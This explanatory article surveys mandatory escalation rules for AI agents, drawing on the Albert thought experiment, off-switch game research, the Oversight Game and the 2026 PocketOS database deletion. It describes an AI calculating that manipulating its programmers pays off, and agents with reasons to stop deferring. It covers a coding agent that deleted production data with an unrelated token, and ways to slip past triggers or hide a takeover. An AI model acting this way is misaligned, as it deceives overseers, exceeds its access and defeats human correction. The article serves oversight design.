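# Mandatory escalation of high-impact AI decisions to human overseers

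## What a mandatory escalation rule is and where the idea came from

A mandatory escalation rule makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system report certain decisions to the people responsible for it, whether or not the system judges that it should. The rule applies to agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions towards a goal rather than only answering questions. An agent's overseers are the people with the right to review, stop or correct it, and in early writing on the subject they are usually its programmers. The rule covers high-impact decisions, whose outcome could be very good, very bad or hard to undo, and leaves the rest to the agent.

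### Albert and the text message

An early version of the idea appeared in a comment on a thought experiment. Douglas Reay posted the thought experiment, *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, on 8 August 2014 to LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI.

In the story, a young AI named Albert is slowly improving its own abilities while its programmers check each change. Albert's goal is to be "friendly", which on LessWrong roughly means aiming at what is good for people. It also tries to be open with its programmers, because it knows it may make mistakes and trusts them to notice. While they are out getting coffee, Albert finds signs online of another AI, Bertram. A Japanese financial company built Bertram to help with its investments and is letting it improve itself as fast as it can. Albert expects Bertram to overtake it soon and sees this as a serious threat to its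 goal.

Reay described a scenario in which an AI called Albert prepares an honest slide presentation asking its programmers to let it improve faster. Albert predicts that they will follow procedure and hope for the best, because they have signed a contract that forbids any speeding-up without an oversight committee's approval. It then works out a second presentation, which uses phrases that echo horror films the programmers have seen and exploits their weak grasp of exponential growth. Albert predicts that this one will work. Reay asked which of the two a truly friendly AI would show.

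Much of the thread was about whether the deception could be justified. One commenter rejected both presentations and wrote that Albert's builders should have programmed it to submit any high-impact utility calculation to them automatically, "without it being an overridable choice on Albert's part". A programmer would then have received a text message warning that Albert was considering manipulating them to avert a possible apocalypse. The commenter added that Albert, which in the story does not want to deceive anyone, could even help build the system.

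The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, gives a general reason to expect temptations like Albert's. It argues that more resources help with nearly any goal, so most goals would set a very capable agent against human interests and give it a reason to deceive its operators. Reay's version of the problem is harder in one way, because Reay stipulates that Albert's goal is good and the temptation still arises.

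### The arithmetic of Albert's choice

The "utility calculations" in the proposal use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number so that an agent can rank its options. Since an action can usually turn out in more than one way, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

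Reay gave no figures, so the numbers below are only for illustration. Suppose Albert assigns 100 to a future that goes well, 0 to one where Bertram takes over, and a penalty of 10 to deceiving its programmers.

- Honest slides: Albert puts the chance of a good future at 40%. The expected utility is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40.
- Manipulative slides: Albert puts the chance at 90%. The expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 − 10 = 80.

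Albert cares about honesty, but manipulation still scores much higher. The honest slides would score higher only if the penalty exceeded 50, which is half the value of the whole future.

Now suppose that Albert has misread the situation. Further down the thread, Reay raised the possibility that Bertram is a short trial run which the company will soon turn off, and that someone leaked the news on purpose to see how Albert would react. The honest slides might then lead to a good future 95% of the time. The manipulative ones might do so only 70% of the time, because they gain speed by cutting the checks on Albert's changes to itself. The scores become 95 and 60. Albert's method is the same in both cases, and only the inputs differ. The practical case for sending the calculation to somebody else is that Albert may have no way to tell which inputs are right, while the programmers, who might have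 arranged the leak, could know at once.

The escalation rule depends on how much is at stake in the choice, regardless of which option scores higher. Up to 100 points are at stake here, compared with perhaps a fraction of a point when Albert decides which of two files to tidy first. (Another commenter doubted that such calculations would be easy to pick out.) The example also shows why the proposal doesn't let Albert override the rule. Under the rule, sending the text message is not one of the options Albert ranks. If it were, it would score badly, because programmers who have been warned are hard to manipulate. Albert would be giving up a plan worth 80 points for something closer to 40.

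### Trigger, report and hold

An escalation rule has up to three parts. The trigger is the condition that sets it off. The report is the message that tells the overseer what the agent is considering. The hold, which some designs leave out, stops the action until the overseer answers.

Albert's rule has a trigger, the high-impact calculation, and a report, the text message, but no explicit hold to make Albert wait. The commenter imagined that Albert would go on to prepare new slides that took account of the broadcast, while the programmers returned to the room knowing that Albert thought the matter important enough to deceive them about. That knowledge is the only protection. It may well be enough in the story, because manipulation works best on people who do not expect it and because Albert can do nothing until the programmers return. It might not be enough for an action that needs no audience.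 One participant wondered why Albert did not ask for permission to hack the power grid and cut off Bertram's electricity. If Albert could do that unaided, the programmers might get the message only after the power was out.

Another reply in the thread supplied the missing part, a hold. Its author wrote that if Albert's safety systems were working, they would have detected the goal of manipulating the programmers as soon as Albert began to work out how, and would have suspended Albert to disk. This hold is drastic because it stops the whole agent and not just one action. It also raised the question of how the system would tell manipulation from ordinary predictions of what the programmers will say, which Albert must make to learn something from them. The question matters more for a hold than for a report, because a false alarm, meaning an escalation of a harmless decision, only makes the programmers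 glance at a phone if the rule just sends messages, but also stops Albert's work if the rule suspends it.

The report's wording was also open to argument. A participant listed as rkyeun in Reay's collected comments and replies wanted Albert to write in the first person, admit that it had found no further options, and ask for help. The programmers would then learn where Albert's reasoning had got stuck, as well as what it was tempted to do.

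### Four designs

People use "the AI checks with a human" to describe arrangements that guarantee quite different things. Here is how four of them would apply to Albert.

| Design | In Albert's case | What the overseer's knowledge depends on | What happens to the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI may ask | Albert tells the programmers if it sees fit | The agent's judgement | It goes ahead unless the agent chooses to wait |
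| The AI is told to ask | Albert's instructions require it to raise such dilemmas | The agent's reading of the instruction, and its obedience | It waits if the agent complies |
| A report goes out automatically | The phone buzzes at the coffee machine | A mechanism that the agent does not control | It can go ahead |
| The action waits for a human | Albert cannot show any slides until a programmer agrees | A gate, meaning a check outside the agent | It does not happen without an answer |

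An instruction to ask, even one worded as mandatory, works only if the agent chooses to ask. Automatic reports and gates are mandatory in the sense the 2014 comment intended, and a designer can combine them.

Building either one lets the overseers leave the agent alone the rest of the time. The commenter understood an AI still under construction to be "mostly trusted in normal circumstances" but not fully trusted with odd cases where a great deal is at stake. The agent therefore gives up some autonomy, but only in the odd cases. This arrangement is worthwhile only if those cases are rare. When someone objected that many of Albert's decisions might have high utility, the reply was that an AI at Albert's stage should not be handling many such decisions. Constant alarms would point to a bug, or to people giving it work it was not ready for. That answer is fair for an AI that works under close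 guidance, but weaker for an agent whose ordinary job is to change the systems on which a business runs.

### A coding agent and a production database

A 2026 incident involving a coding agent showed how little an instruction to ask can guarantee. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April an agent wiped out the customer data of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (2026), a long post by the company's founder, Jer Crane, identifies the agent as the coding tool Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token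 (a string of characters that works like a password) that it found in an unrelated file. That single command deleted the production database, the live one that customers depend on, in nine seconds.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it quoted one of its written rules, which forbade destructive or irreversible git commands unless the user had explicitly requested them. Git is a tool for managing versions of code, so a deletion through a cloud provider's interface arguably fell outside the rule's wording, though hardly outside its purpose. The agent also wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging copy. An explanation that a model gives afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted. If this one is right, though, the PocketOS agent had nothing to hide and did not realize how much was at stake, whereas Albert knew exactly how much was at stake and had a motive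 to keep quiet. A rule that relies on the agent to escalate its own decisions fails in both situations.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, that Railway's interface let any program with a valid token delete data immediately, without any further check. The same deletion made through the company's website could be undone for 48 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data.

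Crane concluded that destructive operations must require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggested typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. An agent can type a name, so only the messages meet his condition, and only if the agent has no access to the phone or the mailbox. With that restriction, his proposal adds a hold to Albert's text message. When the agent issues a command to delete, the gate holds it until a person has seen which database it would destroy and approved it. Abdelwahab describes a similar process for Railway's own built-in assistant, in which users review every destructive operation before it takes effect.

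For commands from outside agents, Railway chose something milder. *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), a notice of 1 May, extended the 48-hour grace period to them, and the company emails the owner a link for restoring the volume. This is an automatic report with a delay rather than a hold, because the deletion becomes final if the owner does nothing. A support thread, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, shows one weakness of the arrangement. The customer who started it, meirelon, saw the volumes still listed, concluded that the deletions had failed, and kept repeating them. Railway replied that the deletions had worked and that it had emailed a restoration link when the deletion was queued.

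Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is a more elaborate example of the bargain over trust. By default, it originally asked for approval before every file change and shell command, so nobody could start a long task and walk away. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this default "purposefully conservative". Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes the newer default, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) lets routine actions through and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment.

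After a block of this kind, the agent usually finds a safer route on its own or asks the user, so a human is not always involved. Manual approval returns only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A user who wants a checkpoint that does not depend on the agent can write an explicit "ask" rule for chosen commands. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* states that these rules apply before the classifier runs and still prompt a person. A team that wants to approve every deletion of its production database would need such a rule.

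### What the designer has to settle

The designer first has to decide whether the agent's own judgement may play any part in triggering a report, because that determines whether the rule is mandatory. If it may not, the designer needs a measure of impact that a machine can apply. The PocketOS deletion was an ordinary web request, so a trigger that listed only database commands would have missed it. The threshold on the impact measure then determines how often the agent interrupts people.

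The rule also has to be kept where neither the agent nor an impatient user can change or disable it. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that skips the permission checks entirely. Even a well-protected rule can fail if the agent benefits from planning around it, so Reay's question about whether a young AI should know that it sends such messages matters in practice. Someone has to receive a report that they can understand and act on, and the designer has to decide what, if anything, the agent does while it waits. The designer also needs a way to test the rule before a real emergency.

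## Whether the AI may decide for itself when to report

The commenter who proposed Albert's text message said little about why an honest agent should have no choice about sending it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, had argued for a stricter rule six years earlier. Other researchers have since instead tried leaving the choice to the agent and giving it a reason to ask.

### A wish to deceive as evidence of a fault

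Yudkowsky (2008), in *Ethical Injunctions*, described an AI whose programmers are still building and testing its goal system, the part that determines what it tries to bring about. A mistake at this stage could leave the AI trying to fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. A clever enough AI would work out that it should hide this goal from the programmers, who would otherwise fix it. If an AI decides to deceive its programmers, something has probably gone wrong with its goals, so Yudkowsky's rule is that it should carry out a controlled shutdown instead of doing what it has decided is right.

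Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives an idea of how strong this evidence could be. Yudkowsky gave no figures, so suppose that 1% of goal systems are faulty, that faulty ones favour deception in 50% of cases, and that sound ones favour it in 0.1%. Out of 10,000 systems:

- 100 are faulty, and 50 of those favour deception.
- 9,900 are sound, and about 10 of those favour deception.

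A system that favours deception therefore has an 83% chance of being faulty (50 out of 60), up from 1% beforehand. This result depends heavily on sound systems almost never favouring deception. If 5% of them did, there would be about 495 sound systems alongside the 50 faulty ones, and the chance of a fault would be only 9%.

Teaching an agent this argument and letting it decide for itself is not enough, because a faulty agent would weigh the answer using its faulty goals. The smiley-face AI could accept that it has an 83% chance of being broken by its programmers' standards and still carry on, because a shutdown means fewer smiley faces. Yudkowsky concluded that the shutdown has to happen automatically, "without the goal system getting another chance to recalculate". A sound AI could agree to this in advance, much as someone might hand over their car keys before drinking at a party.

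He applied the same reasoning to people. Someone who becomes convinced that robbing banks would serve the greater good has more likely made a mistake than found a real exception. Redoing the calculation to allow for that risk may not help, because whatever corrupted the first calculation may also corrupt the second.

With the figures above, about one alarm in six would come from a system with nothing wrong with it, which is a reason to prefer a message like Albert's to a shutdown.

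One reader of the essay asked what would stop the AI from reasoning its way past the shutdown before it triggered, and whether inaction is always safe. Yudkowsky replied that an AI with the right structure would inspect its own code to rule this out. He granted that inaction isn't safe, but thought it safer than running an AI whose moral system has gone wrong. The inspection is reliable only if the AI is sound when it does it, and his reply leaves open whether the rule would survive the AI's later changes to itself.

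### The moral case for an exception

Several participants in *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?* thought that Albert should be free to deceive. One imagined a case in which honesty would almost certainly destroy the world and deception would almost certainly save it. An AI that stayed honest there would hardly deserve to be called "friendly". Another raised the old question of whether to lie to a murderer who asks if your friend is in the house. Most people would say you should. Someone else suggested that the programmers, if wiser and braver, might in retrospect have chosen to be deceived.

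A participant on the other side answered that Albert should commit in advance never to manipulate its programmers. An AI willing to manipulate is less trustworthy in most situations it might face, and manipulation helps in only a few, so Albert should accept that it will sometimes be unlucky and find itself in one of those few. The commitment also serves Albert's own goal, because programmers who can't trust a young AI may never give it the resources to achieve anything. When someone asked whether the commitment should lapse once the AI is much wiser than any human, another participant wanted to postpone that day indefinitely, because such an AI would also be at its most dangerous.

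Another reply was that if Albert trusts the programmers only when they agree with it, they can't catch any of its mistakes.

The broadest objection in the thread was that enforced commitments only give "the genie rules rather than making the genie trustworthy". On this view, a friendly AI doesn't need the rules and an unfriendly one will get around them. This assumes that every AI is either wholly safe or able to defeat any check. The PocketOS agent was not wholly safe, but a confirmation step outside its control would have stopped it.

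In the illustrative figures, Albert expected manipulation to be worth 40 points more than honesty, on a scale where a good future is worth 100. A rule that blocks the manipulation loses those 40 points if Albert is sound. There is a 17% chance that an alarm comes from a sound system, so the average loss is roughly 6.6 points per alarm. The other 83% of alarms come from faulty systems, so the rule is still worth having if a faulty system's deception would do more than about 8 points of harm. A rule that only requires a report should lose less, since programmers who have heard the warning may still agree with Albert.

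Yudkowsky himself doubted that any rule should hold absolutely. His example was the Second World War sabotage of the ferry *Hydro*, which sank with a shipment of heavy water that Germany wanted for its nuclear research. The ferry's watchman had helped the saboteurs, but they didn't warn him, and eighteen people died. Yudkowsky could not bring himself to condemn the saboteurs. He also wrote that an ad hoc patch would not be enough for a self-modifying AI, and that he would build in an injunction only after working out the mathematics, which he had not yet done.

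Another problem is deciding which rules deserve this kind of protection. A commenter on the essay pointed out that people's upbringing may lead them to add "Never question our noble leader" to the list. A duty to report is safer to protect than most rules, because it forbids no conclusion and sends the particular case to someone else.

### Giving the agent a reason to ask

If an agent had its own reason to consult its overseers, there would be less need to force it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when an agent would have such a reason. The agent in the paper tries to maximise the overseer's utility but is unsure what the overseer wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the overseer to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

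Suppose an action is worth +10 to the overseer with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Switching off is worth 0.

- Acting at once: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Deferring to an overseer who never errs: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is worth more because the overseer stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved more generally that, with a perfectly rational overseer, deferring is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The agent benefits because the overseer's answer carries information. If the off switch went off at random, the agent would gain nothing by leaving it connected.

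Real overseers make mistakes. Let e be the chance that the overseer gives the wrong answer, whether by blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth 8 × (1 − e) − 4 × e, or 8 − 12e, which is less than the 4 points from acting at once if the overseer is wrong more than a third of the time.

Now suppose the agent is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting is worth 9.7 and deferring is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so acting is better once the overseer's error rate e exceeds about 2%. The more confident agent therefore ignores the overseer at a much lower error rate, even though the overseer is as reliable as before.

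The size of the possible loss also matters. If the bad outcome were worth −2,000 instead of −20, acting at once would have a negative expected utility even for an agent that was 99% sure. The agent would do better to ask an overseer who erred almost a third of the time than to act or give up. But it would have to know how large the loss could be. An agent that misjudges the stakes, as the PocketOS agent apparently did, sees little reason to ask.

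Hadfield-Menell and colleagues did not think an agent should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They also found that designers can't solve the problem by making the agent as unsure as possible, because an agent with too much doubt does less useful work, and this loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from. Later work has extended the model without removing this tension. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs the agent might hold and any pattern of human error. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), an agent still has less incentive to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and knows the human to be irrational.

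An agent may also lose the uncertainty that makes it defer. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) covers a dispute on this point between MIRI and Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley, where the off-switch game originated. The objection is that an agent can learn what people want by watching them, and once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. If it expects to reach that point, it may avoid a shutdown now so that it can act on its better knowledge later. The original model leaves this out because the overseer's decision is the agent's only source of information. Russell's group acknowledged that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needed, and then decide for itself.

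*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small rate of human error can be enough reason for an AI to stop deferring. In the paper's example, an assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user. It believes the booking's value to the user is between −10 and 90, with every value equally likely, so it is 90% sure that the user would want the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking a user who always answers correctly is worth 40.5. Because asking gains at most half a point, the assistant should stop deferring once the answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time, and people mishear, change their story and deceive themselves more often than that.

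Neth also distinguished deferring from learning. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant loses nothing by hearing the answer, but it would book the hotel even after a "no" because it would consider the refusal too likely to be a mistake. Under an escalation rule, such an agent would have no reason to avoid a report, but it would have a reason to avoid a hold, which would bind it to the overseer's answer. Its behavior depends on its starting beliefs. The off-switch game was appealing because designers would not have to specify human values correctly in advance, but Neth argued that specifying the right starting beliefs is probably just as hard.

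### When the agent knows something the overseer doesn't

Even with a perfectly rational overseer, an agent can have a good reason not to ask. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, changed the game so that each side sees only part of the situation. In their main example, an agent has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system. Only the agent knows whether the code is of the legacy type, written for 1.0, or the modern type, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

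| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing gets deleted) | +5 |

Not running the code has a payoff of 0. If the agent always waits for approval, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the same user policy gives an average of (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. Here the agent skips the question for the user's benefit, because legacy code can do little harm and a user who doesn't know the code's type would often block it needlessly.

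Giving the user more information can make the agent ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the best plan is for the agent to always ask if the user can see only the first digit of the version number. If the user can see the whole number, the best plan is for the agent to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Part of the explanation in examples like these is that a user who knows the agent's policy can infer something about the code from the fact that the agent asked.

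A good report can remove the conflict. If the agent in the main example could tell the user which type of code it had, it could wait every time and the user would approve exactly the right cases, for an average of (3 + 5) / 4 = 2. Garber and colleagues proved more generally that an agent able to pass on everything it has observed can always defer without loss. This is not guaranteed when the channel is limited, and they constructed games in which adding a single message turns an agent that always waits into one that hardly ever does.

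These games last one round, asking carries no penalty, and both sides want the same outcome. The agent's incentive to ask can disappear even under these very favourable assumptions, so the examples are a warning to anyone who wants to rely on it. Garber and colleagues left open how often such cases occur in practice.

### The Oversight Game

Asking does cost something in practice, and an agent has to decide over and over again whether to do it. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, put both facts into their model. They start with an existing agent whose behaviour they don't change and add a layer on top that makes one choice at each step: "play", which means going ahead, or "ask". At the same moment, the overseer chooses between "trust" and "oversee". What happens depends on both choices:

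| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The agent's action goes ahead | The agent's action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The agent's action goes ahead | The overseer can keep it, replace it or shut the agent down |

The top row sets this game apart from a mandatory rule, because even an overseer who is paying full attention can't stop an agent that plays. Overman and Bayati designed the game this way to model situations in which forced intervention is impractical or impossible, and to isolate what would make an agent choose to defer.

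Their Theorem 1 gives two conditions under which the agent's freedom is harmless. First, each side's long-run score must consist of a shared part, called the potential, and a private part that its own behaviour can't affect. If the agent then switches from asking to playing in one situation and is no worse off, the shared part hasn't fallen, because the agent's private part can't have changed. The overseer's score could still drop if the overseer's private part fell, so the second condition, the "ask-burden assumption", requires that this part never falls when the agent asks less. Together, the conditions guarantee that a switch which doesn't hurt the agent doesn't hurt the overseer either.

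The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the agent and the overseer the same reward. The theorem is then almost trivial, since whatever is good for one is by definition good for the other. Assuming a shared reward also excludes the case that worried Yudkowsky, an agent whose goals have gone wrong.

Overman and Bayati offer a weaker guarantee for rewards that differ slightly, but it can be very loose. If each side's reward can differ from the shared one by up to 0.1 per step, and future rewards lose 1% of their weight with each step, the guarantee still allows the overseer to lose up to 40 points, compared with a 50-point penalty for a serious safety violation in their first experiment. That is the worst case, though, and a test with unequal costs for the two sides still ended with no violations.

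Theorem 2 assumes a shared reward that penalizes every unsafe action and, to a lesser degree, asking and overseeing. It also assumes that at least one pair of policies avoids unsafe actions completely. Among such pairs, the one with the least oversight is then stable, meaning neither side can save effort by changing its own policy while still avoiding unsafe actions. To use this result, a designer has to specify in advance which actions are unsafe in which situations.

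The first experiment used a simulated grid of 10 by 12 squares. Overman and Bayati trained an agent to cross it and then put lava in three places along its usual route. The overseer could recognise the lava but didn't know the way to the goal, and could only replace a dangerous move with a random safe one. Asking and overseeing each carried a penalty of 0.1, compared with 50 for a violation, so even a 0.4% chance of preventing a violation would justify doing both. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. The rate of intervention fell from about 50% of steps to 28.2%.

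The second experiment was closer to what today's agents do. It used 144 scenarios adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which AI assistants use tools such as email, payments and smart locks. Many of the instructions leave out something important. For example, one user asks the assistant to place a first trade on the cryptocurrency exchange Binance without saying what to buy or how much. Two copies of a language model with about 30 billion parameters learned separately, one as the agent and the other as the overseer.

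Over ten training runs, the agent asked in an average of 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. The "human" oversaw in 99.8% of risky situations and 2.7% of safe ones. At these rates, the agent would fail to escalate about six of every 1,000 risky decisions. The false alarm rate varied more, reaching 19.3% in one run.

These are good results for voluntary asking, but the test conditions favored it. The researchers had labeled each situation as safe or risky beforehand and trained the agent with penalties based on those labels. The overseer was a model trained alongside the agent, not a person who could get bored or have other work to do. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that tests with real people have yet to be done.

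### Where voluntary asking gives out

An agent that chooses when to ask its overseers protects them if it shares their aims, recognises that it might be wrong and thinks their answer would be useful. It can also ask about things that any simple measure of impact would miss. For example, the agent may be the only one to notice that an instruction to let "the guests" into a house doesn't specify which guests.

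The protection is weakest when the agent is confident and mistaken. The 0.6% of risky decisions it fails to escalate will tend to be those where it saw no reason for doubt, rather than a random sample. An agent with faulty goals will also fail to escalate some decisions where it saw a reason for doubt but had a motive to ignore it. Asking the agent to double-check itself is of limited use, because the second check depends on the same beliefs and goals.

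A mandatory rule changes the top row of the Oversight Game's table, because "play" no longer lets a high-impact action go ahead unseen. The added hold lowers expected utility when the agent's confidence is justified. If the agent is rightly 99% sure of its action and the overseer errs 5% of the time, forcing the agent to defer lowers expected utility from 9.7 to about 9.4. But if the agent is overconfident and the true chance that its action is right is only 80%, deferring raises expected utility from 4 to 7.4. On these figures, the rule raises expected utility overall if there is more than about an 8% chance that the agent is overconfident in this way.

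## Deciding what counts as high-impact

A programmer who wanted Albert, the AI in *What should a friendly AI do, in this situation?*, to text its human overseers about high-impact decisions would have to turn "high impact" into a test that a machine can run. A commenter there doubted that this would be easy, because many of Albert's decisions might have high utility. One reply is that a young AI should seldom face such decisions, but this assumes that utility numbers show which decisions matter, which generally isn't true.

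### Why a threshold on utility fails

Suppose Albert sends a report whenever a choice has more than 50 points of utility at stake. In the earlier figures, the choice between the two slide presentations had up to 100 points at stake. Suppose the choice of which file to tidy first has 0.6 points at stake. Albert then reports the choice of presentation but not the choice of file, as the programmers intended.

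The size of a utility is meaningless until somebody fixes the unit. Multiplying all of Albert's utilities by 100 doesn't change the ranking of his options, so he makes exactly the same choices. But tidying files now has 60 points at stake, and the programmers get a text message about it. If they divide by 100 instead, the slides have only 1 point at stake, and the programmers get no message about the manipulation.

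The programmers could set the threshold relative to a decision they know is trivial. If Albert reports any decision with at least 100 times as much at stake as tidying files, the slides qualify because they have 167 times as much at stake. Rescaling doesn't change this, since it multiplies both stakes by the same factor.

The agent's own utility function still determines the stakes, and one reason for having overseers is that this function may be wrong. Yudkowsky's smiley-face AI would place no value on anything except smiley faces. In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) describe a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified its goal badly. An agent can also underestimate the stakes because its beliefs are mistaken. The PocketOS agent apparently misjudged what it was deleting, so it would have put the stakes near zero whatever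 the unit. A useful trigger therefore needs a measure of impact that doesn't come from the agent's goal.

### Lists of actions and limits on amounts

A designer can list the actions that need review, or list the ones that don't and review the rest. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the second approach. File reads and text searches run without review because they can't change anything. So do edits inside the project folder, which people can check later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and nearly everything else go to a classifier. An action nobody thought of is therefore checked by default. The PocketOS deletion was a web request, so it would have gone to the classifier.

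Lists are predictable, and an agent can't argue its way past them, but the name of an action may not determine what it does. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that runs a project's standard "clean and rebuild" command. The command deletes temporary files in one project, but deletes the source code and its history in another where someone has written the build instructions differently. Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking command runs a tool that destroys a file. With no approval step, 71.6% of the tasks ended in harm. A checker that relied mainly on fixed rules about the command's text reduced this only to 69.6%.

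An agent can get around a limit on amounts by splitting a large transfer into smaller ones. If it has to report any transfer above £1,000, it can move £90,000 in 100 transfers of £900 without a single report. With a limit of £1,000 on the running total for each day, the second transfer would trigger a report. But the designer then has to decide which transfers to add together, because the agent could also spread them over several weeks or accounts, or pass some of them to another agent.

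Impact can also be split up unintentionally. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015) pointed out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* that many AIs could together have a large impact even if each one's impact is small. They proposed making each AI indifferent to what the others do, but called this a patch for one particular problem.

Anthropic applies the running-total principle to commands. Its classifier treats a chain of linked commands as one action, and if an agent writes a program to a file and then runs it, the classifier checks the program's contents. This should catch many simple attempts to split a harmful action into smaller steps. An attacker could still spread a harmful change over separate commands that each look harmless, and Wu and colleagues list this among the attacks they did not test.

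### Whether the action can be undone

The PocketOS deletion mattered because the company could not reverse it, and an escalation trigger can test directly for irreversibility. Anthropic graded past Claude Code sessions for harm on a scale from 0 to 10 that depends largely on reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file, which affects only the local workspace and can be fully undone, scores 0. Deleting rows from a production database scores 7. Irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10.

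Reversibility depends on the circumstances as well as on the command. One git command throws away all changes that the user hasn't saved to the project's history, which could be a day's work or nothing. Claude Code's classifier now receives the state of the project before it classifies such a command. A trigger for Railway's customers would similarly have needed to distinguish deletions made through the website, which allowed an undo, from those made through the programming interface.

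Taken literally, though, the test would flag everything. Armstrong and Levinstein observed that whatever an AI does or doesn't do permanently changes the future. In their example, an AI serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits on the morning of a very close election, and the voter's mood decides the result. They concluded that an impact should count only if someone could have predicted it.

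The ability to undo an agent's changes can also give a false sense of safety, because restoring a file doesn't help once the agent has sent a password to a stranger. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent which files each command has changed and lets it reverse the changes. On 682 programming tasks, 21.2% of the runs with YoloFS ended in harm, compared with 19.7% when the agent ran with no approval step.

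Some reversible actions are disruptive enough that they should still be reported. In one session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of programs running on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Restarting those jobs would not have recovered the lost hours.

### Measuring the change in the world

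Lists and reversibility tests both need someone to think of the relevant dangers. Armstrong and Levinstein tried to define impact without naming specific dangers. Their AI maximises U = u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R is a penalty for its impact on the world, and μ sets the penalty's weight.

To calculate R, the AI compares two forecasts, one for the world in which it is running and one for a world in which a chance fault kept it switched off. The forecasts cover millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. In the simplest version, R is the largest difference between the probabilities the two forecasts give to any combination of these facts. The facts don't need to matter in themselves, because the hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them.

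The task score u must have an upper limit, or the AI would accept any penalty in return for a large enough success. If u runs from 0 to 1 and μ is 1, an action with a penalty above 1 is always worse than doing nothing.

Choosing μ is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein describe a designer who starts with a very high value, so that the AI does nothing, and lowers it gradually. The AI might still do nothing after a million steps, then skip past useful work into dangerous behaviour on the next. An escalation rule could use R as a trigger instead of a penalty and report any plan that scores above a threshold. The threshold would be just as hard to choose, but the designer could start low and accept too many reports while learning which scores are normal.

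It is also unclear whether useful work can ever score low. Even the news that an AI had done something might influence politics or later research. *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*, an earlier forum post by Armstrong, describes a hypothetical AI that builds one paperclip inside a sealed box. A commenter argued that a strong penalty would stop the AI from making anything useful, while a weak one might allow it to make the paperclip and then quietly take over the universe so that nobody ever found out. Armstrong replied that the penalty depends on what the AI itself can detect, so hiding a takeover from people would not lower it. The commenter answered that a well-hidden takeover might still score low enough to be acceptable. This is a reason for an escalation rule not to let the agent calculate its own score.

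### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues proposed a measure that needs fewer facts about the world. Called attainable utility preservation, it scores an action by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer picks a set of test goals. For each one, the agent estimates how well it could pursue the goal after taking the action, and how well it could pursue it after doing nothing for one step instead. The impact score is the sum of the differences between these estimates, with gains and losses counted equally.

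Suppose an agent at a car-rental firm has three test goals: sending today's emails, preparing the monthly accounts and looking up old bookings. If it does nothing, it can score 10 points on each.

| Action | Emails | Accounts | Bookings | Impact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Delete the customer database | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 + 8 + 9 = 17 |
| Rename a file | 10 | 9.5 | 10 | 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 |

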